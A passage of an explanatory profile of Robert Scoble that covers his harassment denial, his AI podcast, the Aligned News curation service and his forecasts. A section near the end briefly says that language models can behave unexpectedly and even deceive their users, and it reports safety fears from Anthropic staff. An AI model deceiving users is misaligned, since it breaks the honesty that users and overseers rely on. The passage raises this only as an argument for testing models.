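Three days later, on October 25, Scoble contradicted this in a long blog post called "No, of that I'm innocent," which he said his lawyer had advised him not to write. The Facebook apology was deleted.

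IBTimes UK's *Tech blogger Robert Scoble denies harassment claims* gives the fullest account of the post. Scoble denied sexually harassing anyone and said Israel had misquoted him. He wrote that each of the women had used "grains of truth to sell false narrative." He suggested that they may have felt peer pressure to join the #MeToo movement or felt slighted for other reasons, though he said he would not speculate about their motives. He also gave his version of his dealings with four of them.

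He also criticized TechCrunch and Business Insider as "gossip blogs" that had rushed to publish. He was sorry that so many women felt wronged by him, and he apologized to women in general for inappropriate jokes. But he said the inaccuracies in the coverage made it hard to be apologetic about the specific allegations.

He also argued that he could not have committed sexual harassment even if everything said about him were true, because he had no employees, did not invest in companies, and had never been able to "make or break" the careers of the women who accused him.

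This was wrong about what harassment is. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law says that a harasser can be a co-worker or even a customer. The Stanford law professor Michele Dauber said in USA Today's *Robert Scoble Denies Sexual Misconduct Allegations* (2017) that conduct can be harassing even if it creates no legal liability. Fortune's *Robert Scoble, George H.W. Bush, Another Uber Lawsuit* (2017) objected that he did have power over these women's careers, because of his standing in the industry. Greer had given a similar reason for keeping quiet at Rackspace.

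Scoble and his accusers flatly disagreed about whether the women's accounts were accurate, which a bad definition of harassment does not settle. In the quoted parts of his Facebook apology, he speaks generally and admits no particular act. Greer, however, answered his denial by posting screenshots of a Facebook comment in which he had apologized to her and called his behavior "disgusting." IBTimes UK noted that his post did not address Norton's accusation.

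### The Infinite Retina and the turn to AI

In the same post, Scoble announced a new company, LightPitch. Fortune and IBTimes UK did not mention it in their coverage, and it is unclear what became of it.

The Transformation Group, meanwhile, moved away from AR. Israel (2018), in *AI Century Draft Introduction*, predicted that AI would be the dominant influence on work and culture for at least 75 years. Earlier, in November 2017, he had told subscribers to his newsletter, AR Business World, that AR on phones was only a transitional technology and that affordable headsets might not reach a mass market for up to five years. The next spring he interviewed Emotiv, whose devices let people move objects with brainwaves. He realized the story had nothing to do with AR but that his readers needed it anyway, so he renamed the newsletter AI Business World. The firm also began to cover robots, drones,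 self-driving cars and chatbots.

Israel made these changes with Irena Cronin, a former Wall Street analyst who had joined as head of research in October 2017, the month Scoble left. She became the firm's president in May 2018, and the two planned a book about AI for early 2019.

Cronin next wrote a book with Scoble, *The Infinite Retina*, which came out in May 2020. It was about spatial computing, meaning computing that works in three-dimensional space. Cronin and Scoble argued that AR, VR, robots and self-driving cars were parts of one technological shift, because they all depend on machines that can map and interpret their surroundings. They described its likely effects on industries such as transportation, manufacturing and health care.

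Scoble had already compared glasses to self-driving cars in 2017, so this extended his earlier thinking. It was also a safer position for him, because progress in cars or robots could still support the larger claim if glasses were late. By September 2020 he was working with companies that used spatial computing, according to a profile by AXSchat, although he was taking time off after finishing the book.

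His turn to AI is hard to date, because AI had been part of his argument for smart glasses since 2016. By 2025 he was hosting the Unaligned podcast and putting AI first. He told Double Tap that Meta's Ray-Bans were "the AI wearable that really stuck with everyday people" and praised their sound, camera and style, whereas in 2016 he had expected people to buy smart glasses for the three-dimensional images.

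## How does he select AI news on X, and what does he say about AI?

Scoble selects AI news in two ways. On Unaligned, the podcast he started in 2024, he chooses a startup and interviews its founder. On X, he has sorted more than 100,000 accounts into lists, and an automated service called Aligned News picks stories from their posts.

### A vacuum salesman comes to the house

Most of the guests on Scoble's *Unaligned with Robert Scoble* have a product to show. In six consecutive episodes, he talked to people behind a robot vacuum, an AI app for beginners, a customer-feedback tool, a program that builds apps from written prompts, a suite of AI tools for businesses, and a project that helps teachers plan lessons.

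He found one of these guests through a post by an investor at Menlo Ventures, who wrote that a developer tool called Marblism had blown him away. Scoble then interviewed its founder, Ulric Musset.

For the vacuum episode, Mehul Nariyawala, a founder of Matic, gave an in-depth demonstration at Scoble's home. Scoble called the episode "The newfangled vacuum salesman" and told viewers that the good stuff started about 30 minutes in. He thought the Matic was the best example he had seen of AI and computer vision changing consumer electronics. It recognizes cords and the fringes of rugs, so it doesn't get stuck on them or chew up an expensive carpet. It also scans the home in 3D as it moves. The roller's design keeps pet hair from clogging it, though this has nothing to do with AI.

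At Channel 9, Scoble had walked into engineers' offices with a camcorder. Now the founder came to him, but he still wanted the person who built the product to show it working. A demonstration is a good way to find out whether a vacuum can steer around a cord, but it reveals little about whether the roller will still run freely after a year of long dog hair, or whether a rival's machine works as well. Scoble's notes for the episode list no price or drawbacks, though the episode's title suggests he knew he was getting a sales pitch.

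### Why X?

Scoble's lists depend on AI people continuing to post on X, and so far they have. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (September 2026) describes new models, research papers, demos, job changes and technical arguments appearing there in real time, often before anyone else has reported them. AI researchers were an influential group on Twitter before Musk bought it. Researchers at Chinese labs now use X to reach readers abroad, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opened an account in July 2026.

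Meta's Threads has overtaken X in daily users on phones, with 141.5 million to X's 125 million in January 2026, and AI enthusiasts are a tiny part of X's users. This hardly matters to Scoble, who needs the few thousand people who make the news more than he needs a large audience.

A bigger problem is that people post selectively. A startup is more likely to announce its launch on X than to announce that its first customers have stopped using the product. Someone who follows AI news only on X will therefore hear a lot about what companies are releasing and much less about how those products work out for a hospital or a factory.

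Scoble also competes with X's owner. Musk's AI company, xAI, acquired X, and its model Grok can read the timelines of users who connect their accounts. If X includes software that summarizes its posts, the main thing Scoble can add is knowing whom to follow.

### From 63 lists to a page of news

Aligned News starts with 63 X lists that Scoble made by hand, covering more than 100,000 accounts. An account called TechFollow gave the same figures in a post carried by the news aggregator PulseAugur, and described Aligned News as an AI-generated product that had replaced Scoble's traditional curation. TechFollow probably got the figures from Scoble or the service, since it gave no indication that it had counted them itself.

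Each time the software sweeps the lists, it collects between 3,000 and 7,000 posts. It finds relevant ones using more than 100 keywords and semantic search, which matches posts by meaning. For example, a search about household robots could turn up a post about a machine that folds laundry even if the post doesn't contain the word "robot".

The software then looks for patterns across the lists. For example, if researchers and investors are both discussing a new model, that is a better sign of its importance than a burst of excitement among investors alone. Finally, the service sorts its findings into sections. It has free and paid tiers.

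A sweep of 7,000 posts can include at most 7 percent of the 100,000 accounts in the pool, even if every post comes from a different person. That isn't necessarily a fault, because most people have no AI news to report on a given day. But a few people who post constantly could easily supply much of the material.

Looking for patterns across lists can also mislead, because a false rumor can spread from researchers to investors as fast as a true story. When people on five lists repeat one company's announcement, it still has only one source. The software would have to trace posts to their origin to distinguish this from five independent reports, and it is unclear whether it does.

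Scoble uses his own judgment mainly at the start, when he decides whom to put on a list. At Microsoft he had searched for complaints about the company, read them himself and added his own comments. Aligned News can cover far more posts than he could read, but even a well-chosen list can lead to a bad story, because a reliable researcher may pass on something wrong or make a joke that the software interprets literally.

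### What Levangie Labs does

Levangie Labs, a San Francisco startup that builds AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), is the company connected with Scoble's automated reporting. Happenstance's *Brayden Levangie*, an apparently machine-written profile of the founder, says that he and his company have collaborated with Scoble on "agentic reporting" and demonstrations. The profile is weak evidence of who built what, and one of the sources it cites is an interview that never mentions Scoble.

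That interview, *How a twenty-year-old Is forcing enterprises to rethink automation*, by David Cushman of the analyst firm HFS Research, is more useful on what the company sells. Levangie, then 20, calls his product a "cognitive architecture." It runs on top of language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and is meant to get work done rather than hold a conversation. A person gives it an objective, and it runs an internal dialogue, makes a plan, acts on it and learns from the result, continuing until it meets the objective.

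Levangie puts the most emphasis on what he calls episodic memory. Many AI products store a few facts about a user and retrieve them later, but he says his agents remember experiences. He compares this to being told you made a mistake in a presentation and remembering the criticism when you prepare the next one. This kind of memory could help a news service, since an agent that had once promoted a fake product leak might be more careful with the next one.

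The company also has an agent that builds new agents to pursue goals that clients describe in ordinary language. Levangie says people should act as "creative directors," who decide what is worth doing and let software do it. As far as is known, Scoble's role in Aligned News fits that description fairly well.

Levangie's claims about results are much harder to assess. He says one agent read a book on patent law by the founder of a law firm and then did complex casework as well as a partner with several years' experience. He doesn't say who judged the work, how many cases there were or how many mistakes the agent made. Another agent, at a climate technology investment firm, supposedly predicted which company the firm was about to back. One correct prediction is weak evidence without knowing how many predictions the agent made.

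He also says that his agents need no further human input once they have a goal, but in both of these stories people gave the agent feedback. Cushman had seen demonstrations and thought the system could compete with leading commercial agents such as Devin, which writes software. He was sympathetic to the company, though. HFS promotes the idea that software will take over services people now perform, and he presented Levangie's company as the closest thing to it that HFS had seen.

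None of this shows that Aligned News is unreliable. To find out, someone would have to check a month of its stories for accuracy and count the important stories it missed.

### 13,000 founders

Scoble also claims to list 13,000 AI founders on X, but he has not published a definition of an AI founder. The term could cover anyone from someone training a new language model to someone who has added a chatbot to a travel website. Co-founders may be counted separately, so the number of companies is probably well below 13,000, and some of those will have closed.

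He also has not said whether he removed duplicates. One person can have two accounts or appear on two lists, so 13,000 could be too high a count of the founders on his lists. It could also be far below the number of founders in the world, because the lists leave out founders who don't use X, however important their companies are.

Scoble could estimate how many of the people in his collection really founded an AI company by picking 200 names at random and looking them up. This would take one person a few days and give the share of founders to within about seven percentage points. Without that check, 13,000 is best read as the size of his collection rather than a count of AI founders. The collection may still be excellent for finding startups to interview, since a few hundred wrong entries would do little harm there.

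### Who reads him, and who pays?

Scoble had about 586,000 followers on X in June 2026, but he had a large social media audience before he turned to AI. The count includes people who followed him years ago for Google Glass and no longer read his posts, so it is a poor measure of how many people get AI news from him now.

It is unclear whether Scoble curates AI news full-time. Aligned News has a paid tier, but it is not known how many people subscribe or how he and Levangie Labs divide the work or the income.

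When Scoble worked at Rackspace and Fast Company, readers could see who paid for his videos. His enthusiasm for an AI company is harder to weigh now without knowing whether anyone in the industry pays him. There's no evidence that a company has paid to appear in his lists or on his podcast, and he was enthusiastic about new products long before he covered AI. He could still save readers some guessing by briefly stating where his income comes from.

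### Being watched, and trusting the people who build AI

In July 2026 Scoble posted that he accepted being watched by AI because of the benefits he got. The Matic vacuum, for example, can see the fringe of a rug and so doesn't get stuck on it, but it also scans the rest of the house.

This is a reasonable choice for Scoble himself. He has been an early user of devices with cameras for years and knows roughly what he is giving up. But his guests haven't made the same choice, and neither has someone who walks past a person wearing camera glasses. His former colleague Jeremiah Owyang made a similar objection in the Facebook dispute of 2008.

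He also said that month that meeting the people who build language models had left him unworried. He has certainly met more of them than most people, and a visitor can sometimes tell whether engineers take a problem seriously or have never thought about it.

But it is weak evidence about the models. Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text and then adjust it, rather than writing its behavior line by line, so it can behave in ways they neither intended nor expected. A kind and conscientious engineer can build a system that deceives its users, and one has to test the system to find out whether it does. Scoble also tends to meet people who are happy to be interviewed about their work, and they are probably more optimistic than their colleagues.

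Some of the people who build these models are worried about them. In September 2026, two months after Scoble's post, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X and explained his safety concerns in a thread. Axios reported that the post had over 100 million views. Another Anthropic employee responded that he thought there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade. These two employees may not represent the industry, and they may be wrong, but their fears deserve some weight from anyone who finds the builders' character reassuring.

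Scoble's views are less clear on regulation and on when, if ever, AI will match people at most tasks, a level often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He can be unworried after meeting developers without holding a particular position on either. For example, someone could trust the engineers and still want the government to inspect their work.

### Driverless cars by July 2030

Scoble's most testable statement from July 2026 is his forecast that driverless cars will reach almost all of America by July 2030, along with AR glasses and humanoid robots in homes.

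Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company has an obvious interest in a favorable result, but the number of miles is large. Scoble and Israel had no comparable evidence when they made their forecast about driverless cars in 2016.

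On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one had no fix yet.

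City service continued, so this doesn't refute Scoble's forecast, but it does show that expanding beyond dense cities is difficult. A driverless taxi can do good business in a dense city without using freeways, but much of America is suburbs and small towns, where many ordinary trips need them. Thinly populated places also have fewer passengers to pay for each car. Safer cars would help with freeway driving but do little about the shortage of passengers.

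Much depends on what "reach" means. If it means a driverless car can make a trip almost anywhere in the country, that seems possible by July 2030, since a private car with good enough software might meet the test without any taxi service. If it means people can order a ride almost anywhere, that seems very unlikely by then, since companies would need to build depots and hire support staff in thousands of places in under four years.

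Scoble's forecasts about glasses and humanoid robots should be judged separately on availability and adoption, because a product can be on sale long before most people want it. His 2016 forecasts about glasses failed even though companies later sold them. He could again be right that companies will build home robots but years early about when people will live with them.
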